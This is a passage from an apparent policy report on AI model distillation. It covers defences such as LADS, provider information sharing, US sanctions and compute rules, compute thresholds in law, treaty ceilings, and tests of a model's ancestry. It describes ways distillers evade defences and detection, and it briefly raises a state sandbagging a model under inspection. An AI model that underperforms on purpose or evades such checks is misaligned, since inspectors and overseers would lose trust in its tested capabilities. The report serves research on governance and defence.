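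LADS's guarantee concerns the gap between a student model's error on its training data and its error on new data. With *K* accounts sending *T* requests each, the theoretical upper bound on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). If all the requests are the same, LADS changes this to 1/√*T*, which makes the bound ten times higher for a distiller with 100 accounts. If the prompts vary and fall into *N* topic buckets, the main term is 1/√(*NT*). The guarantee is therefore strongest when a distiller has many more accounts than topics.

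Diao and colleagues tested the method with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and ten wordings of each question. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave prompts in the same bucket the same seed only 70 percent of the time. The table shows the students' percentage scores on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and one programming test (HumanEval).

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain lost |
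|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

The students kept between 56 and 81 percent of what they would otherwise have gained. That is a useful reduction, but a distiller would still find the training worthwhile. In a separate test with image models, the effect depended heavily on how much of the randomness was shared and how much of the sorting was correct. The statistical distance between the student's images and real photographs, where lower is better, was 8.5 without LADS and 29.8 with both settings at 100 percent. With both at 70 percent, it was only 9.2.

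Diao and colleagues point out that a distiller could send all its similar questions through the same account, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets. The first method looks simple, but a monitor can more easily spot an account that asks ten thousand questions about trigonometry. Legitimate users with several accounts, such as large academic testing projects, would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest that providers offer these users separate access.

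Defences that spoil the teacher's traces may also fail if the student later trains with RL, which rewards correct answers regardless of the traces the student learned from.

### Sharing warnings between developers

A distiller that one provider blocks can go to another. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to one unnamed person familiar with the company, cited in a Reuters report that Constantin (2026) relays in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The switch may not have hurt Moonshot's distillation much, since Guha and colleagues found that a model with lower test scores can be the better teacher.

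Developers can make it harder for distillers to switch providers by warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum published a guide to common distillation methods and targets in February 2026, and Anthropic hopes the findings in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) will help others recognise similar patterns. Descriptions of methods help providers design their monitoring, but to catch a particular distiller that moves, they would also need to exchange details such as payment cards, network addresses and the names of resellers. Other firms have already given Anthropic some help of this kind.

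Sharing detections could in principle make a large difference. Suppose four providers each have an independent 80 percent chance of detecting a distiller. If they share nothing, the distiller needs only one provider to miss it, which has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, chance of happening. If all four ban the distiller after any one detects it, it escapes only when all four miss it, which has a 0.16 percent chance. Real providers look for similar signs and tend to miss the same distillers, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

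A shared list of flagged customers also spreads mistakes. If four providers share a list and each wrongly flags 1 percent of its customers, someone who uses all four has about a 4 percent chance of losing access to all of them, so the list would need an appeals process. Sharing also can't stop a distiller from using open models.

### Legislation and sanctions

A White House memorandum, NSTM-4, and a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283), deal with distillation. A presidential memorandum can direct federal agencies but can't create a crime, and a bill has no force until it becomes law. Just Security argues that new legislation would take time and that the government should use its existing powers.

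It proposes three stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so anyone supplying them with goods under US export control would need a licence, which the department would normally refuse. To list a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. The president would then declare an emergency, bar American cloud companies from providing the listed companies with computing power for training, and freeze the American assets of resellers and individuals involved in distillation. If the companies still didn't stop, he would impose full sanctions on them and on foreign businesses that helped them.

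These measures aim to make distillation unprofitable, whereas a provider's defences only make it harder. Just Security recommends that each measure come with conditions for lifting it, so that a company has a reason to stop distilling.

Zhipu, one of the accused companies and now also known as Z.ai, has already been through the first stage. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion article, notes that the company released a competitive model, GLM-4.5, about six months later, and concludes that the restrictions are counterproductive. That conclusion is too strong, because Zhipu might have progressed faster without them. But the listing didn't stop the company, and Anthropic alleges that it was still distilling Claude in the summer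 of 2026.

Listed companies can also get around the restrictions by creating new subsidiaries, which some did within weeks of being listed, according to research cited by Just Security. A Commerce Department rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any business at least half owned by a listed company, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

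Sanctions could hurt businesses and governments that already use Chinese models. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals, which the United States has little capacity to process. Just Security considers these risks acceptable because Chinese military and intelligence agencies might use the copied capabilities. According to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, the US government recently added more companies to a sanctions list while tightening its chip controls, but did not announce this as punishment for distillation.

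### The rule on overseas data centres

The most clearly binding measure so far restricts access to computing power. Since 2022, Nvidia has needed an American licence to export its H100 chip to China, but Chinese companies could rent such chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a French translation of a Reuters report, gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. It says the rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for eligible American companies.

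Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get permission. The department decides case by case, so nobody yet knows how much access Chinese companies will lose.

*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a report by Lin for the broadcaster VOA, cites Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution. Chan expects defences against distillation to take effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt post-training, which developers use to improve a model between major releases. Limits on computing power mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

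Some arithmetic supports his claim. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷. They could train a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over the distillation data (7.7 × 10²⁰ operations) in about 43 minutes. Pretraining DeepSeek's base model (3.3 × 10²⁴) would take about four months, and a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore makes it much harder to build a much larger base model, while leaving training on a competitor's answers almost unrestricted.

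RL makes the distinction less clear because it is part of post-training but can require a lot of computing power, especially for long agent tasks. The 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training would take 750 chips about eight days, and developers have since used far more. A follower short of chips may be able to copy a teacher's agent but lack the computing power to make the copy reliable.

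Chinese developers still have other ways to get computing power under the rule. Just Security cites a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe, and Chinese developers are adapting their software to Huawei's chips. Some of the cost of the rule falls on Asian data centres that had rented to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has more computing capacity than it can use.

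### The delay to GLM-5.5

The first reported sign that these measures work is a delay at Z.ai. On 26 November 2026, Reuters cited two unnamed people as saying that the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective defences against distillation were partly responsible. The person also said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new computing rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

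The rule took effect only a week before the report, so it probably explains little of the delay up to then, unless data centres had started turning Z.ai away in advance. The only earlier cause that Reuters' source named was the defences against distillation. But one person's account of a partial cause is weak evidence, and an insider may find it easier to blame American restrictions than the company's own engineers. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.ai's latest release. A model that much larger could easily fall behind schedule without outside interference.

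That latest release, GLM-5.4, came out three days before the Reuters report. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If the company's claim is true, the flagship's delay has set back its capabilities less than one would expect from the missed date.

Moonshot seems more exposed to the computing rule because it rents most of its chips abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that in the worst case, if Moonshot loses all its overseas access, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. That could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Another person said that defences against distillation had already slowed the company's work. Moonshot attributes K3's improvements to changes in the model's design rather than to distillation.

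The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the government and American developers. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow from 3–6 months to about 9. That estimate relies partly on the Artificial Analysis index, which had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores, so it is better read as a guess about direction than as a measurement.

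Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the restrictions could make China's AI industry less dependent on foreign suppliers over time. Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers by perhaps a year or two; otherwise, it could hold back their largest models for much longer.

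### What a delayed follower keeps

Limits on computing power probably delay a follower's flagship models the most, while defences against distillation probably delay its smaller updates the most. Neither takes away the models or data the follower already has. Z.ai can keep using GLM-5.4 while it waits for GLM-5.5, and a distiller whose accounts Anthropic has closed can keep training new students on the answers it saved. If the distiller later gets more chips, it can also train a better base model on those answers and learn more from them than it could at first.

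A government comes closest to removing a capability when it takes away the computing power needed to use it. A company that lost all its chips would still have its weights but could no longer serve customers or run thousands of agents. The overseas data centre rule isn't strict enough to have that effect, because Kimi K2.5 runs on eight large chips, and 750 of them could run more than 90 copies. If a model's weights are open, taking chips from its developer also doesn't stop others who have downloaded the weights from using it.

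## What the spread does to numerical limits

Arms control agreements often limit how many weapons of a given kind a state may hold. Such a limit affects exploits, which expire, differently from AI capabilities, which mostly don't.

### A stock that decays and a stock that accumulates

Suppose a state holds *S* working exploits, acquires *a* new ones each year and loses a share *d* of its stock each year to patches and rewrites. Next year's stock is

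Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) Sₜ + a

The stock stops changing when losses equal gains, at *S* = *a*/*d*. With the RAND study's average life of 6.9 years, *d* is about 1/6.9, or 14.5 percent, so a state that acquires 20 exploits a year ends up with about 138. (The 13.5 percent yearly risk calculated earlier would give 148, because the formula would then ignore exploits that expire in the year the state acquires them.)

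For released AI models, *d* is close to zero. The table starts both stocks at 138, with 20 additions a year each, to show what happens if the additions stop.

| Years from now | Exploits, additions continue | Exploits, additions stop | Released models, additions continue | Released models, additions stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 5 | 138 | 63 | 238 | 138 |
| 10 | 138 | 29 | 338 | 138 |
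| 20 | 138 | 6 | 538 | 138 |

If a state stops acquiring exploits, about half of its stock expires within five years, whereas if developers stop releasing AI models, the number already released stays the same. If the state acquires 10 exploits a year instead of 20, its stock falls towards 69. If developers release 10 models a year instead of 20, the number of released models still grows, but half as fast.

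The model assumes that exploits expire at the same rate whatever their age, which roughly fits the RAND data. But a state can lose many exploits at once when a new operating system protection blocks a whole class of them.

AI could also change both the average life of an exploit and the number a state acquires each year. If better searching by defenders cut the average life to two years, 20 new exploits a year would sustain a stock of only 40. But a state with a model that is good at finding flaws might acquire far more than 20. If it acquired 200 a year and the average life didn't change, it could destroy its entire stock and rebuild it to 138 in about nine months. A limit on exploits would therefore constrain a state much less if it didn't also cover the models that find them.

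For AI, the table also leaves out how many people have each model. After a halt on releases, people can still copy, fine-tune and distill the 138 models already out, so the number of holders can keep rising while the number of models stays the same.

### When an old model still matters

Old models lose value as new ones appear in areas where relative capability matters, which are mostly those where people compete. In these areas, the stock of useful capabilities does decay. A trading firm gains little from a model that is worse than its rivals' models. An attacker with an old flaw-finding model will find few flaws in a network whose owner has already searched it with a newer one.

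Absolute capability matters where the target doesn't improve. If a model can help someone make a known poison, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the poison weaker. A model that can break into unpatched hospital computers can keep doing so until they are patched.

The objection also creates a problem for anyone who wants a halt, because a successful halt would stop most of the decline in old models' usefulness to attackers. Old models lose relative value only because developers keep making better ones. Suppose the best models improve by 10 points a year on some scale. A three-year-old model is 30 points behind today and would be 50 behind in two years, but if a halt stops progress now, the gap stays at 30. Defenders would still have the better existing models and could install them more widely, but they would get no new ones.

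### What an agreement could count

A limit on the number of copies of a model would be pointless, because even a very large model fits on a portable drive, so inspectors would have little to look for.

Counting distinct models is not much better, because it is unclear where one model ends and another begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pretraining run and everything its provider later develops from it as one model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These definitions make sense for deciding who must file documents, but they would be useless as units for a ceiling. A company could develop twenty specialised versions of a model and still have one,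 and the 100,000 models made from Qwen would add almost nothing to the total.

Regulators have mostly based their numerical limits on training compute. This measure has advantages because developers plan compute in advance and need large numbers of chips to supply it. The European Commission also points out that it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. But the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and distillation is one of the main reasons it is imperfect.

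### A student below the line

In the earlier example, a 32-billion-parameter student was trained on 800,000 answers from a teacher. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and New York and California set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The table lists the compute that went into the student. The compute for producing the answers is calculated for a very large teacher that would use a trillion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter.

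| Item | FLOP | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| One pass of fine-tuning on the answers | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.008% |
| Generating the 800,000 answers | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.08% |
| Generating nine discarded answers for each one kept | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Training the teacher | 10²⁶ | 1,000% |

Without the last row, the student's total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both limits. Counting the compute used to generate data hardly changes the total, even when the distiller discards most of the answers. A distiller that kept every answer would have to generate and train on about 3 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP this way. Those tokens would cost around $60 million at the example's price of $20 per million tokens.

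The student won't inherit everything from its teacher, but that is little comfort to a regulator who is worried about one narrow skill.

A rule could also count the teacher's training compute, shown in the last row. Every student of this teacher would then be over the limit, including one trained on a thousand answers to school mathematics problems. The distiller would also need to know how much compute the teacher took, which closed developers keep secret. Web pages contain so many answers from older models that almost any new base model has had some teachers by accident. The rule could count only a share of the teacher's compute, but nobody knows how to work out a fair share, for the same reason that nobody can say what percentage of a model's ability comes from distillation.

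Lowering the threshold would cover this student model, but also many others. DeepSeek's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the 147,000 chip-hours of later training add only about 2 × 10²³ on the assumptions used before. R1 itself, which matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, was therefore at about a third of the EU's threshold. Some of the trouble with compute thresholds comes from better training methods and would exist without distillation.

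### How laws treat distilled models

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in June 2025 by passing the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or a model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

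The second definition was narrower than it looks:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which the student learns from examples. A developer that used the teacher just to grade the student's attempts in RL would probably have been outside it.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student copied for one skill might not qualify, and the public doesn't know how large most closed teachers are.
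- The teacher had to meet the first definition. A student distilled from another student was outside, however capable it was.
- The compute cost included only the final training run. In the earlier example, fine-tuning cost about $1,100, and even the base model's pretraining, at $4.8 million, came in under the floor.

The bill's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would legally have had a frontier model but no obligations under the bill. In practice the clause would mainly have covered the smaller versions that big developers distil from their own models. That would have had some value, since many customers use those versions, but it would have done little about the spread to other developers.

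The distillation clause never took effect. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed both the clause and the $100 million test. The law applies from 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification.

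This wording comes from California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the same 10²⁶ threshold and also includes later modifications. Legislators considered a wider scope, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed foundation models below the compute threshold and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department now makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. If distilled models turn out to be a problem, the legislature will have to pass another act to include them.

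The two state laws cover some derived models. If someone fine-tunes an open model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the original training run counts towards the new model's total. But New York's definition of a frontier developer requires the person to have used that much compute themselves, so someone who downloaded the model and modified it with little compute probably has no duties. A distilled student that started from a smaller base model doesn't even meet the definition of a frontier model.

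The EU's accounting is more thorough. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate training data that isn't public. If they generated 100 samples to select the best 10, they must count the compute for all 100. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute behind those weights counts too. But the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. This exception fits badly with the general rule, because a teacher's training contributes to what its students can do, but it avoids the problems of counting that compute.

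Under these rules, the student in the example would be a general-purpose model because it is above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but the EU would not presume that it posed systemic risk. Its developer might not count as its provider, because the test is a third of the base model's compute, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one pass of distillation uses less than a thousandth of that. If the distiller can't find out or estimate the base model's compute, the test becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fine-tuning on 800,000 answers uses far less than that, even including the compute for generating them.

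The EU has another way to reach such a model, which the two states lack. Whatever a model's training compute, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A student that matched its teacher could qualify, but somebody would have to notice it and show what it can do. The Commission also expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. A student that reaches last year's frontier may therefore be exempt because this year's models are better, even if it has the same dangerous skill that once made its teacher a concern. This makes the test a poor one for risks that depend on absolute capability, though it is sensible for risks that depend on relative capability.

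The thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites a report that an internal Commission note listed a review of them among the year's priorities. The 10²³ threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

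### A ceiling instead of a trigger

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. Developers may cross a threshold as often as they like, but doing so brings duties such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. This makes the thresholds easy to undermine through distillation, since there are always models above them to serve as teachers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and it would require monitoring of training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty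 would also restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build or the agreement harder to verify.

The distillation example would also fall below these limits. Pretraining a new base model at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, but people already have such models. One pass of distillation on a downloaded model takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen chips of the speed assumed earlier could do it in about 33 hours.

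This matters less under the treaty than it would under the state laws. If nobody may train above the ceiling, the only teachers above it are the ones that existed when the treaty began. Distillation would spread their capabilities to more people and smaller machines, but going much beyond those capabilities would take more compute. The treaty is meant above all to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people, so some spread of today's models is tolerable, though it would not be for a government worried about terrorists using them.

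Better training methods are a bigger problem for this kind of ceiling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, the limit has to fall at the same rate to keep capability constant:

Lₜ = L₀ / rᵗ

If the limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. At Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold yearly fall, it would be 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen chips could do a run at the first limit in about 67 days and one at the second in under two days. At the faster rate, inspectors would have to find clusters below the size that must be declared under the treaty. The restrictions on research are meant to keep *r* low, and a halt on large runs would help, since the most important advances have needed a lot of compute to develop. We can only guess how low *r* would go, because the estimates all come from years when developers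 were racing to improve.

### Where to apply the limit

Because released capabilities don't expire, one response is to apply limits before the first release. This is the easiest time to act, since a dangerous capability that nobody releases never enters the stock of available capabilities. Keeping the weights private would not be enough, because customers could still distill a capability sold through an API. The developer would have to apply the limit before the first sale or sell only to customers it had checked carefully.

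This works only if every capable developer holds back. Suppose ten developers can build a capability and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it unreleased in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, and over three years it drops to 21 percent. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build the capability and the chance that all of them hold back falls further. The first developer's restraint then delays release roughly until the next developer builds it. Developers also don't always know what their models can do, because users find new abilities after release by adding tools or fine-tuning.

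Others would limit chips, which governments can count far more easily than files. Unlike model weights, chips also wear out, so the first formula applies to them with a *d* well above zero. If chips last six years on average and fail at a constant rate (a rough assumption for hardware), about 40 percent of them would remain five years after production stopped. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the number in use, while a limit on models could only keep the number of models from growing.

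But if the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold each year, a training run would need 243 times less compute after five years. The remaining 40 percent of chips could then do nearly 100 times as many runs at that level as all the chips could at the start. Chip limits also do little about open models that already exist. The smaller ones run on ordinary computers, so a government that wanted to stop people using them would have to control those computers.

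Helen Toner assumes that capabilities will spread anyway. In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe what preparing could involve. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, and divide it into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For attacks on hospitals, these might be prosecuting ransomware gangs, patching hospital computers and keeping backups that the attacker can't reach.

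Adaptation can give AI capabilities something like the expiry that exploits have. Suppose *n* dangerous capabilities appear each year, defences take *T* years from a capability's first appearance, and the buffer is *B* years. If *T* is longer than *B*, the number of widely available capabilities without a defence settles at

U = n × (T − B)

Suppose two new capabilities appear each year, each takes two years to prepare for, and each has a six-month buffer before it spreads. At any given time, three capabilities will have spread while preparations for them are still unfinished. If limits extend the buffer to a year, that number falls to two. If preparation takes one year instead, it falls to one, and with both changes it falls to zero. A limit that delays a capability by only a few months can therefore be worth having, provided someone uses that time to prepare.

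The weakness of this position is *T*. AISI's measured lag for cyber skills was four to seven months, but many hospitals and water companies take years to replace old systems. Some threats may have no affordable defence, and *U* would then keep growing like the stock of released models in the first table. The buffer also starts when the capability first exists, but the people who need to prepare may not hear of it until its developer announces it. If a company waits three months to announce a capability with a six-month buffer, defenders have only three months left to prepare.

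The right limit therefore depends on how long the defence would take. Patching software against a better flaw-finding model takes months, so a modest delay helps a lot. Protecting whole populations against new biological weapons could take a decade or more, far longer than any delay measured so far. If a capability helps people make such weapons, only a limit before its first release would be enough, and that limit would have to bind every developer able to build it.

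## What the spread does to declarations

In arms control, a declaration is a list of the weapons a state holds and, usually, where it keeps them. Inspectors can check the list by counting the weapons at the declared sites, and a weapon found anywhere else is evidence of a violation.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared their stockpiles in this way, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then observed the destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, according to the OPCW (2023). Nobody can guarantee that the lists were complete, and The Journal, an Irish news site, mentioned a belief that some states keep secret reserves. But listing a shell of nerve agent did not make it useless or create another, and a destroyed shell is gone for good. Declaring an exploit in enough detail to check it can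 make it useless, while declaring an AI model in that much detail can create a second copy, and nobody can be sure of destroying every copy.

### Why states don't declare exploits

To inspect a cyberweapon, inspectors have to read its code. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, points out that once other states know the code, they can patch their systems and update their malware detection, which makes the weapon useless. In the meantime they can use the flaw against anyone who hasn't patched, as attackers did with EternalBlue. A vaguer declaration, such as "we hold 138 exploits", would protect the exploits but give inspectors almost nothing to check. To find undeclared exploits, inspectors would need access to the government's entire network, because code is easy to copy and move. Roguski thinks no state would accept that.

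Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, treats disclosure as the practical form of disarmament. A government reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker fixes it, and nobody has to count anything. Governments disclose selectively. Roguski cites figures suggesting that even states with disclosure policies report only about 90 percent of the flaws they discover, and quotes an official who called demands for immediate disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

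*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states compare their exploit stockpiles without revealing them. Each state describes a flaw by its type, the affected product and the vulnerable function. The states' computers then compare the descriptions using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that produces a joint result while keeping each participant's data secret. The system reports only the matches. If two rivals learn they have the same exploit, each has less reason to keep it, because the other may already have protected itself. They might then agree to report the flaw.

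If two states each held 138 exploits and 5.7 percent matched, one of the RAND overlap figures, the system would find about eight matches. The real overlap between governments could be quite different. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that two states may describe the same flaw differently, or different flaws identically. A state can also leave out its best exploits, so although the system might shrink stockpiles, it wouldn't reveal how large they are.

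### What a state gives away by declaring a model

A state that declares an AI model can reveal the model's existence, its outputs, the method behind it or its weights. The state's losses rise steeply from the first of these to the last.

After a state declares that it has a model able to find flaws in operating systems, it can keep using the model. The state does lose some surprise, because rivals learn that the capability is achievable and defenders learn what to prepare for. But inspectors can't check a declaration made without evidence, and a state might exaggerate its capability to deter a rival or understate it to avoid alarming one.

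To back up the claim, the state could describe how it trained the model. A rival would learn fairly little from the total compute and model size, but a great deal from the training data, the design of the rewards and the record of failed experiments, which could save it months of work. Inspectors would remember what they had read, so a state that later left the agreement could not make that information secret again.

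Inspectors could instead test the model themselves, but their tests would produce outputs that could be used to train another model. AISI's short cyber tests produce 350 answers per model, and the s1 student needed only 1,000 examples, so a thorough inspection across several fields could yield enough training text, especially if it included reasoning traces. The state could run the tests in a guarded room and release only the scores, but inspectors would then have trouble telling whether the state had trained the model to do badly on purpose or had put a weaker model in its place.

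Handing inspectors the weights would settle most questions about what the model can do, but they would then have the model itself, and one of them could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

A cryptographic hash solves a small part of this problem. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing one weight produces a completely different code. If the state declares the hash of a weights file, inspectors can later confirm that the file under test is the declared one. But the hash doesn't reveal the weights or what the model can do, and it can't identify a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning changes the file.

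### A list of what exists at a minimum

Suppose the United States declared GPT-6 Astra. *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, in The Indian Express, cites a report by The Information that the two companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train models they released in October 2026. If the report's unnamed sources are right, the American declaration would be accurate but would leave out two models with some of Astra's abilities. China could declare those two models without knowing or saying where the abilities came from. If someone in a country outside the agreement trained a third such model, no declaration would include it.

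Better defences would reduce only the number of new student models. According to the same article, Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent.

A state also can't prove that it has given up a capability. Inspectors can watch officials erase a file and crush the drives, but they can't rule out another copy. If 20 organisations hold a model and each has an independent 99 percent chance of having deleted every copy, there is an 82 percent chance that all of them have. For an open model with 1,000 holders, the chance is 0.004 percent. Even complete deletion would leave the student models distilled from it and the knowledge of how to train another. A state can more credibly promise to stop running a model at scale, because that takes chips that inspectors can monitor.

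A list of AI models therefore records a minimum of what exists. Declarations of chemical weapons were also minimums, but the declared stocks shrank as states destroyed them, while a model's entry would have to stay on the list indefinitely. The list would still help defenders, who need to know that a capability exists more than they need to know how many people have it. It would be a poor way to compare two states' strength, because the state with the shorter list might have downloaded or distilled much of what the other declared.

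### Testing a model's ancestry

Inspectors could find some of the missing entries if they could tell from a model itself where it came from. This is easiest when someone has copied the weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, and two models that started from different numbers are unlikely to end up with closely matching weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to test whether two models share a starting point. It reports that the tests still work after long fine-tuning, and that one version withstands attempts to disguise the copy and could identify which parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had gone into a smaller one. But the tests need both sets of weights, which states would be reluctant to provide, and they don't detect a student model that started from its own random numbers and learned only from the teacher's text.

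Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the ability to query both models. They give each one the same random pieces of text and count how often the two choose the same next token:

μ = matching tokens / number of prompts

They then compare this share with the shares for several unrelated models. If a model matches its suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any of the others, they conclude that it was derived from that parent. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all real ones. The largest models had only 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test models whose origin had been deliberately hidden. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not guaranteeing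 a limit on false positives. It proposes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, with a chosen level of confidence that the set includes all the true ones.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student may share no weights with its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for it by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself:

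score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

Here *ℓ_S* measures how badly the suspect predicts a possible teacher's text, and *ℓ_R* measures the same for the earlier version. A high score means the suspect's recent training made it better at predicting that teacher's text. The earlier version is needed as a baseline because some text is easy for every model to predict.

When Rawat and colleagues knew that one of four candidates was the teacher, their method picked the right one almost every time. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was much harder. The method was right in 83 percent of cases when they set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 61 percent when the teacher was new to it. When they had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the method's success at naming R1 as the teacher fell to zero. This is a serious problem for closed models,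 whose developers hide the traces. A developer could run the test on its own hidden traces, but everyone else would have to trust its result or be given the traces, which are excellent training material.

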